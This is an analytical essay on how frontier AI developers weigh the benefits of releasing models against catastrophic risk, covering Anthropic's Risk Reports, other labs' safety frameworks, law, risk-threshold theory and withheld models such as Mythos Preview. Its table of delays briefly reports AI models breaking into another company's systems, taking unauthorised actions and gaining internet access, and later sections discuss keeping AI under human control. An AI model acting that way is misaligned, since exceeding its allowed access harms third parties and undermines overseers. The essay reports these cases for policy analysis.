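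In his November essay, Amodei argues that developers can change the odds of an AI disaster. He says that treating AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, where the only question is whether the benefits are worth the gamble, is "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation". If he is right, a yes-or-no judgment that benefits exceed risks leaves out the most useful comparison, which is between releasing a model now and releasing it after more safety work.

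### What the two Risk Reports weighed

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. The company judged the risk from each main threat to be low and concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because this work kept it in a position to do beneficial things.

Most of those benefits are not the ones critics of precaution have in mind. Anthropic limited the analysis to the difference it makes beyond what the AI industry would do without it. It named three ways it can make a difference: putting extra effort into uses such as medicine and education; developing safety practices, making them cheap enough for a competitive company and hoping that others copy them; and telling governments and the public what AI systems can do.

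So the loss Anthropic considered was that of its place among the leading developers. That is reasonable to consider when deciding whether the company should exist, but it is little help in deciding whether to release a given model in March or in May. Anthropic would lose its place after a two-month delay only if competitors were very close behind. But a hospital that could have used the model would lose two months of help even if Anthropic's position did not change.

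The February report contains a few numbers about benefits. Nonprofit organisations get a discount of 70 to 75 percent on some of Anthropic's products, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific databases and literature in the previous 28 days. These figures show that people use the products, but not how much better off the users are or how much worse off they would have been with an older model.

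Anthropic acknowledged that its discussion of benefits was brief and expected the section to matter more if risks rose. It also admitted that its work speeds up other developers, and that it was not obvious whether faster AI development was good or bad for the world overall. Anthropic treated this uncertainty as a caveat, but a critic could say it undermines the whole determination, because a company that does not know whether speed is beneficial cannot know whether delay is harmful.

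In one passage, the developer did weigh the cost of a particular safeguard. Its strongest filters targeted people seeking help with known weapons, and it considered extending them to research that could lead to new ones. It warned that covering every such use "could have serious costs to society" by slowing useful work in the life sciences, and it was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test. It did not estimate how much research the filters would slow. In a new policy published the same month, it nevertheless planned to extend its protections to the most likely routes to new weapons. By the summer it had extended them widely, and Mowshowitz writes that with the model Mythos 5 it ended up "imposing draconian classifiers on everything biological".

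In its second report, in August, Anthropic again found that continuing to develop AI passed a cost-benefit test, according to Mowshowitz. The benefits it listed included support for safety laws, refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, research on its models' character, and openness about its own mistakes. The list also included its handling of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic counted a delay as a benefit to the world. Calculating the net benefit would require subtracting what everyone else lost by not having the model.

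The August report gave more numbers for the risks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the chance that someone creates and uses a biological weapon much worse than Covid. It put the chance that a given group makes a serious attempt at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that a successful group then uses the weapon or lets it escape within a decade at 5 to 20 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. Anthropic's overall range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, matches the result for ten such groups.

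Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are far too low, and readers can debate that because the numbers are given. Without similar numbers for the benefits, readers can't debate their size in the same way or check whether they are large enough to justify a risk at the upper end of the range.

Some figures exist outside the safety framework. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. A delay would postpone benefits like these. Estimating the cost of delay from the first figure would require knowing how many of the flaws an older model would have found, how quickly programmers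 repaired them, and how many of them attackers would have exploited in the meantime.

### Can anyone check the weighing?

Mowshowitz answered Anthropic's favourable verdict on itself with "They would think that." He can see both sides, but he doubts that a company can be objective about whether its own existence benefits the world. His objection applies more strongly to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy than to version 2.1. Anthropic judged its own compliance under the older version too, but an outsider could at least compare its safeguards with a published standard. A release now depends much more on whether the company finds its own argument convincing.

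He also regrets the loss of the original idea, which was that a developer would commit in advance to taking a certain step if a certain thing happened. He now expects developers to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act cautiously if a model looks dangerous without crossing it. He would like them to honour a threshold even when they think it wasteful, because people in a hurry to release something are good at finding reasons to go ahead. On this view, a developer should sometimes accept a delay without calculating the harm it would do. The next section considers whether a threshold ought to work that way.

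The risk estimates have already needed correction. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August document downgraded the company's February verdict. For about 11 months, the filters against biological weapons had not covered conversations between Anthropic's models and the contractors who rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people took part in these conversations. Anthropic still considered the biological risk low, so its overall conclusion stood. But it had reached the February conclusion without knowing about the gap, and a determination that depends on low risk can be wrong if the evidence for low risk is incomplete.

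METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two outside reviews of the risk estimates in the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, the company also supplied extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

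Each of these reviews covered one of the risk sections. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers whether a report has enough information to assess the risks, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how the company could reduce risk further. It does not ask them to check the benefits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any part of a report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for August.

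### When the argument depends on competitors

Anthropic sets itself a stricter procedure when it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must publish an analysis of how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', say how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. It must also analyse "the benefits, if any" of keeping its present models available or building better ones, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy.

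If this marginal-risk argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust have to approve the report. Anthropic therefore has to give its most detailed account of benefits only in the most dangerous situation. It judged the risks low in both 2026 reports, so it has not yet had to produce such an account.

The argument predates version 3.0. A footnote in version 2.1 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Since version 3.0, every promise to delay, and not only an exception, has depended partly on competitors.

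In its current policy, Anthropic describes three competitive situations and promises to delay in two of them, but only for "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that could replace its whole research staff at a comparable cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
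- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it at least matches their safety.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Benefits do not appear in either promise to delay. When Anthropic is well ahead, users have no comparable model to turn to, so they lose more from a delay than they would if several companies offered something similar. Yet this is when the company promises to wait for as long as safety requires. The promise makes sense only if the delay also prevents more harm, which is plausible because holding back a dangerous model keeps the danger out of the world when no competitor is about to release an equally dangerous one. When competitors are level, a delay may prevent less harm. It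 might even add to the danger, a possibility that a later section examines.

The promises to delay take effect only if Anthropic decides that a model is highly capable. In July it revised the definition to exclude models when AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace of progress stays the same. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August the company believed AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident of this than before because its models had begun to reach the top scores on its tests. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says that by November Anthropic had activated part of the policy as it prepared to go public.

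### Other developers

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, comes closest to making benefits part of the release decision. When a model has a dangerous ability, staff must reduce the risk to low or medium. They must then send a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, arguing that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives or their delegates make the final decision on release.

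Because of the order of these steps, Microsoft will not release a model whose risk stays high, however useful it is, and may also reject a medium-risk model if its benefits are too small. In Anthropic's determination, small benefits can also block a release, but large ones can justify a release that the risk would otherwise rule out. Microsoft gives no method for measuring benefits. If it cannot reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause until it can, but it does not mention the downsides of pausing.

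Meta wrote more broadly in its Frontier AI Framework, also published in February 2025, that it would consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release advanced AI. It sorted models by risk and said it would stop developing those in the critical category, withhold those in the high category, and release those in the moderate category with suitable safeguards. It did not say how large a benefit would justify a given level of risk.

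The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a test based only on risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI builds the models for their benefits, but benefits are not part of the test. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 text describes its position before then.

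When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it warned that strict security could slow innovation and make AI less widely available, and it wanted to balance those losses against the risks. In the 2025 versions, however, release depends on a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are under control. A governance body inside the company decides whether the argument is adequate. The balance between losses and risks affects how strict Google DeepMind's standards are, much as it did in the early versions of Anthropic's framework.

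Under its February 2025 framework, Amazon will not release a model that exceeds its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a numerical limit for acceptable risk: its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests. It set no limit on how many harmless questions a model may wrongly refuse, although a filter can meet a strict limit on dangerous answers by refusing many harmless requests.

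| Framework | Where benefits enter | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 (2025) | In choosing thresholds and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | In a determination every three to six months | The same two; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major part |
| Microsoft (2025) | In the recommendation to release | Executives or their delegates |
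| Meta (2025) | In a general promise to consider them | Senior leaders |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | In the purpose of the framework | Company leaders, advised by a staff group |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | In the purpose of the framework | An internal governance body |
| Amazon (2025) | In the purpose of the framework | Senior leaders |

The developers also differ in what they would do if a competitor were less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. The footnote to Anthropic's version 2.1 set no such lower limit.

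Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It gave no conditions comparable to OpenAI's.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon account for other developers differently, in how they measure danger. Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to tools people already have, including models with public weights, and Amazon compares the help a model gives with that from other public research and tools. As public models improve, each new model adds less, so it may pass these tests even though it is more capable than earlier models.

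All these clauses can shorten a delay, but none does so because of the benefits users are missing. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model, users have a substitute and lose less by waiting for OpenAI's. OpenAI is still allowed to release sooner, because its caution now prevents less harm.

### What the law allows

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the strictest of the three main texts on this point. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models promise to define in advance which risks they will accept, to allow a margin for error, and to go ahead only if a model's risks fall within those limits. The Code has no provision for accepting a risk outside the limits because of a model's benefits. But signatories set the limits themselves, so they could take benefits into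 account when doing so.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, leaves developers almost entirely free to decide whether to count the cost of not deploying. Large developers must publish a framework, explain how they assess catastrophic risks and review their safeguards when they decide on a release. They may not make false or misleading statements about those risks. The law sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not prevent a company from arguing that the benefits justify it. Anthropic documents its compliance with such laws separately, because their definitions of catastrophic risk differ from its own.

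The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have given developers a strong reason to estimate the cost of delaying a release. It would have forbidden them to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the likely harm with the burden of preventing it and the usefulness of the activity, so a developer accused of breaking the law could have defended itself by showing what a delay would have cost. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law, which relies on disclosure.

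## Should a capability threshold take benefits into account?

Regulators of older technologies have used three kinds of rule to decide how much danger is too much, and each handles benefits differently.

A fixed ceiling is a level of risk that nobody may exceed, however useful the activity. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In a full weighing, the regulator sets no ceiling and allows the activity if its expected benefits are larger than its expected harms.

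British safety law combines the two. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below a lower limit, nobody has to reduce it further. Between the limits, whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the danger it removed. For a member of the public, the upper limit for a British nuclear plant is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year of operation, and the lower limit is 1 in a million.

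In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) surveyed such rules to see what AI developers could borrow. They distinguish a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A risk threshold directly sets how much danger is acceptable, but a model's risk is much harder to estimate than its abilities because there have been few incidents to learn from.

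They therefore recommend that a developer first choose a risk threshold and work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. The developer can then set the capability threshold at the point where, without stronger safeguards, the risk would exceed the risk threshold. Benefits can affect the choice of risk threshold even if the developer later tests only for abilities.

In 2024, developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, without asking how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues warned that this could make thresholds too strict, since criminals may not have access to the model and society may have improved its defences.

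### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model and can either release it now or spend three months on better safeguards first. If it waits, 1,000 people whom the model would have saved will die. If it releases the model now, there is a probability p that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe that kills 1 million people. Suppose the better safeguards would remove this danger completely.

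Releasing the model now causes p × 1,000,000 expected deaths, and waiting causes 1,000. The two are equal when p = 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 1,000. The developer should wait if the catastrophe is more likely than that and release the model if it is less likely.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Deaths caused by waiting | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
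| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If the harm is ten times as large, or the benefit a tenth as large, the developer should accept only a tenth of the probability of harm. When that probability is 1 in 5,000, the developer should release a model if delaying it would lead to 1,000 deaths, but hold it back if the delay would lead to 100.

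The result also depends on how much waiting reduces the risk. If the new safeguards would prevent only half of such catastrophes, waiting saves p × 500,000 lives and the break-even probability doubles to 1 in 500.

Now suppose the developer puts the probability at 1 in 2,000, so that an immediate release would cause 500 expected deaths. Weighing the deaths from each option favours release, because waiting would lead to 1,000 deaths, but a fixed ceiling of 1 in 10,000 forbids it.

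Under an ALARP rule with an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, the developer may release the model but must first consider less burdensome precautions. Suppose a filter would cut the probability to 1 in 10,000, saving 400 expected lives, but would block so much medical research that the model saved 500 fewer people. A full weighing of risks and benefits would rule out the filter, but the ALARP rule requires it because 500 is not grossly disproportionate to 400. Also waiting three months would then lead to another 500 deaths while preventing the remaining 100 expected deaths. Whether five to one is "grossly disproportionate" is a matter of judgement, and vagueness is one of the main complaints about ALARP. Critics also say that it makes people too cautious and stifles innovation.

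In practice, the developer has to infer the probability from imperfect tests. Imagine 10 million models, of which 1 in 10,000 would cause the catastrophe if released. A test flags 90 percent of these dangerous models and 5 percent of the harmless ones, so it flags 900 dangerous models and about 500,000 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 1 in 560 chance of being dangerous, while one that passes has about a 1 in 95,000 chance.

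The developer should hold back every flagged model if waiting leads to 1,000 deaths, even though more than 99 percent of those models are harmless, but should release them all if waiting leads to 10,000 deaths. The test results are the same in both cases, so a threshold that ignores benefits will lead to the wrong decision in one of them.

### Error rates in drug trials

Drug regulators face the same problem with clinical trials, which can pass a useless drug or fail a good one. They usually allow a drug with no effect at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, whether the disease kills within months or is rarely fatal.

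Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019) which error rate would do the least expected harm for each disease. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. They estimated the relative size of these harms from data on how much life and health Americans lose to each disease.

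For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best error rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. By this measure, the usual standard is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and about twice as lax as it should be for prostate cancer. Counting benefits can therefore make a rule stricter. By the same reasoning, an AI model that is only slightly more useful than the one people already have should face a lower threshold than a much more useful one.

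The method is easier to apply to drugs than to AI models. Health agencies know roughly how many people die of pancreatic cancer each year, but nobody has comparable figures for the harm a new general-purpose model would prevent. Regulators also judge many drugs, so the harm from a few bad approvals need not outweigh the lives saved by the good ones, whereas a single missed danger in an AI model could outweigh the benefits of every other model approved.

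### Reasons to leave benefits out

The developer that estimates a model's benefits also profits from releasing it. In the worked example, raising the estimated benefit from 1,000 lives to 10,000 raises the acceptable probability of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Outsiders would struggle to disprove the higher benefit estimate, since the model hasn't yet helped anyone.

Sincere optimism, like greed, can lead people to find a large benefit in almost any release. Someone might do this if they believe, as Amodei does, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Amodei himself, however, concluded that progress should slow down.

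Leaving benefits out does not remove this conflict of interest, because the developer also estimates the risk. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on risk gives companies a reason to underestimate it. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies divide a danger into stages and have a different assessor estimate each one. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps people plan an attack, and another how much it helps them obtain the pathogen. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily tell which answer would bring the total risk below the limit.

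Setting a fixed limit in advance may also make it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished and customers are waiting, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. GovAI thinks Anthropic's earlier promise to pause had some of this effect, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. It doesn't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends the release. But Anthropic could rewrite its promise, and did so in February 2026. A fixed limit is much harder to change if someone other than the developer controls it.

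Another objection to weighing benefits against risks is that the people at risk haven't agreed to the danger. If nothing limits this weighing, a large enough gain for a model's users can justify any danger to everyone else. Many regulators prevent this by limiting the risk to each individual, often to a 1 in a million chance of death per year. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons. The lack of consent is a good reason for a low limit, but it can't justify a limit of zero, since almost every useful technology endangers somebody who didn't agree to it. Delay also harms people without their consent, such as those who die waiting for a cure.

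Finally, some losses cannot be repaired. If only expected deaths count, a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people is as bad as certainly killing ten. The Dutch nuclear regulator treats large accidents as much worse than that count implies. Its annual limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, compared with tenfold in the worked example.

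The case for a threshold that ignores benefits is stronger when a society could not recover from the catastrophe. But a regulator could get the same result in a cost-benefit analysis by giving extra weight to deaths in large disasters. Irreparable harm is therefore a reason to require much larger benefits for a given risk, and it justifies ignoring benefits only if no benefit could ever be large enough.

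### The price hidden in a ceiling

Setting a ceiling on risk implies a judgment about how much the benefits are worth, even if the policy never mentions them. In the worked example, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 blocks any release that would cause more than 100 expected deaths. For a model just above the ceiling, blocking release is right only if the delay would lead to no more than about 100 deaths. If the delay would lead to 1,000, about ten people would die for each one saved, and nobody could tell this from reading the policy.

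Existing risk limits imply very different tradeoffs between safety and benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report maximum acceptable probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry. Some industries may warrant higher limits because they are more useful or because precautions cost them more. But few regulators seem to have weighed these factors systematically, and most appear to have copied limits from elsewhere.

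Shipping is an exception. Maritime regulators looked at aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and calculated how much benefit it produced for each death. They used this ratio to decide how much risk was acceptable at sea. They measured aviation's benefit by companies' revenue, a measure that would leave out much of AI's benefit.

Koessler and colleagues resolve part of the dispute by distinguishing setting a limit from applying it. Safety guidance often says that benefits do not count once a risk is above the unacceptable level. The researchers interpret this as a rule for applying the limit, and argue that whoever sets it should always consider benefits. For example, a regulator could decide that advanced models are useful enough to justify a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a particular catastrophe. It would publish that number and then refuse to consider benefits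 when assessing a company's finished model.

This arrangement protects the decision from the excitement and commercial pressure around a particular release, but it requires the regulator to guess how useful future models will be. If a model turns out to be ten times as useful as expected, the limit will be too strict for it. The regulator will then need a way to change the limit that companies can't use every time they want an exception.

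Another problem is that risk estimates are unreliable. For example, Anthropic's August estimate for biological weapons covered such a wide range that a limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade would fall well inside it.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They would even let a developer keep a capability threshold that seems too loose if the capabilities bring substantial benefits. This flexibility is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it gives the developer another chance to justify going ahead based on its own view of the benefits. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

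### The temptation not to declare a threshold crossed

A strict rule can also distort the tests it depends on. Holden Karnofsky, who led development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, gave this as one reason for changing the policy. Under the old version, crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very costly protections or even a pause. As GovAI explains, this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

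Karnofsky had felt great pressure to find that Anthropic's models were below the thresholds and that its safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. The opposite finding could have seriously damaged Anthropic and, in his view, would have brought the public little benefit. He expected the next thresholds to require protecting models against theft by governments, which might have meant pausing development for years.

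Ambiguous evidence makes the temptation worse, because the consequences of each answer can then easily influence the people who have to choose. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to expect a single line between safe and dangerous models.

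If a developer is allowed to release a risky model whose benefits are large enough, it can admit that the risk is high without automatically having to withhold the model. Its risk estimates may then be more honest, but it may also report a serious danger accurately and release the model anyway.

Critics replied that the promise to pause had been central to the policy and that people had relied on it, some when choosing their careers. They argued that if a company can drop a commitment once it becomes burdensome, it was never much of a commitment. Some also feared that releasing models without proof of safety would become normal if no developer promised to provide it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance but thought the broken promises had made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another.

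Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and that a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can force a company to do things that don't improve safety. He wanted as much safety as possible for a given burden on the business. GovAI largely accepted his reasoning and preferred an honest policy to promises the company would not keep, but it objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

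That objection points to a different remedy, in which an outside evaluator with full access to a model could decide whether it had crossed a threshold. The developer's incentive to say no would then matter much less. Sports authorities handle athletes' incentive to hide doping in the same way, by having someone else test them rather than by abolishing the bans. Dropping the automatic pause also hasn't completely removed the incentive, since Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances if it decides that a model is "highly capable".

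### A limit that no benefit can buy off

Some people would weigh benefits against ordinary risks but not against the loss of human control over AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people. They thought every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

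The post lists benefits of AI, including faster scientific discovery, help in finding treatments for diseases and better defences against cyberattack, and it calls continuing to build smarter AI "imperative". But it treats human control as something that no amount of these benefits could justify giving up. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same.

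A rule that ignores benefits is simple to apply when the outcome is certain, but a developer will only know that a system has some chance of escaping control. If any chance is too much, the rule prohibits anyone from ever building superintelligence, and perhaps some of the weaker systems that OpenAI considers it imperative to build. If a chance of 1 in 100,000 is acceptable, someone has to explain why the limit is not 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. That is hard to explain without mentioning what people would gain from the technology, so whoever sets the limit ends up considering benefits anyway.

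Amodei has taken a similar position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as writing that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. For now, Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's great benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. So even people who agree that no benefit could justify an unsafe system may disagree about whether to stop now.

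OpenAI's proposal would turn the principle into a series of thresholds. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but not because a model was useful. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to developers that did not.

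## Which models have been withheld, and what did the waiting cost?

Developers have announced only a handful of withheld models and paused training runs, and most of these delays lasted between a few days and a few months. Outsiders can usually check how long a delay lasted and who still had access, but they have much less evidence about what users missed or what harm the delay prevented. No developer has published an estimate of what the public lost because of a delay.

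| Case | Length of the delay | Stated reason | What the public could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) | Almost nine months for the full model | Fear of mass-produced false text | Smaller versions |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview (2026) | Nine weeks from its announcement to the first public model of its class | Skill at cyberattack | Anthropic's Opus models |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 19 days | A US government order | Anthropic's other models |
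| Training at OpenAI (August 2026) | Two weeks | Its models broke into another company's systems | All released models |
| Training at Anthropic (summer 2026) | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models | All released models |
| Training and testing at OpenAI (September 2026) | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | All released models |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Planned for October; a successor came out in November | Poor results in alignment tests | GPT-6 Astra |
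| Anthropic's next pretraining run (2026) | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | All released models |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version. The full model could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Safety frameworks did not exist yet, so OpenAI relied on its own judgement. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

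The public probably lost little. GPT-2 was a curiosity for most people and a research tool for a few, and in August two researchers at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 of computing. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fears may have been exaggerated, but OpenAI had released the smaller versions first partly to look for such evidence, and a serious problem in May would have given it a reason to stop.

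### Mythos Preview

Seven years later, Anthropic withheld a much more useful model, Mythos Preview. Employees began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after the company spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had never taken this precaution before an internal launch, but it was worried about the model's general abilities. In later tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic concluded that general access could help attackers as well as defenders, so it gave the model to a small number of partners.

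No capability threshold required Anthropic to withhold the model. In a footnote to the system card, its published account of the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It judged that the catastrophic risks its policy covers remained low, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. Anthropic's framework would therefore have allowed it to sell the best-known withheld model of 2026, and critics who blame thresholds for the public's wait are mistaken.

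Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, used the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

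At those prices, a job in which the model read 2 million tokens of code and wrote 200,000 would cost $75. Many companies could have afforded that, but few people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot would have used the model often. Ordinary users therefore probably lost less from the delay than one would guess from the model's abilities alone.

How long the public waited is harder to establish than it seems. In October, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's conduct. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's account that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards.

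That makes about four months, but the delay due to safety was probably shorter. In February Anthropic had only an early version, and a developer normally needs some weeks to finish and test a model before selling it. The public waited until June 9, which was a delay of nine weeks if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model when it announced it on April 7, or 15 weeks if it could have sold the early version on the day its staff got it.

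Anthropic said on April 7 that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so these partners hardly waited at all. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this early access already counted as a public deployment, so Anthropic should have published its risk analysis sooner. If so, the framework required Anthropic to publish the analysis in this case, but not to wait.

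Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. In June it released a newer and more capable model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, had filters, while Mythos 5 had the relevant filters lifted and went only to a few trusted partners.

### What users missed

Anthropic's customers had Opus 4.6 when the company announced Mythos Preview, and by June they had Opus 4.8. Their loss during those months was the difference between these models and a Mythos-class model, on the tasks where that difference mattered.

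The wait mattered a good deal to some people. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz described a "step change". Fable 5 found real problems in one of his drafts and helped with things that had not been worth asking of earlier models. He also went back to improving his browser extension. But Fable 5 was slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8, and he thought users often would not need to make that trade. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one enthusiastic blogger, but it fits what one would expect if waiting caused a large loss on hard tasks and almost none on routine ones.

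He also called Fable 5 the best model available to the public. If he was right, no rival had sold anything better in the meantime, so users could not have avoided the loss by switching suppliers. Users lose more from a delay by the leading developer than from an equally long delay by a developer in third place.

Fable 5's safeguards continued to hinder biologists after June. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, and Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026), reported that in Anthropic's tests, an August update cut the number of biology questions redirected to a weaker model by about 85 percent.

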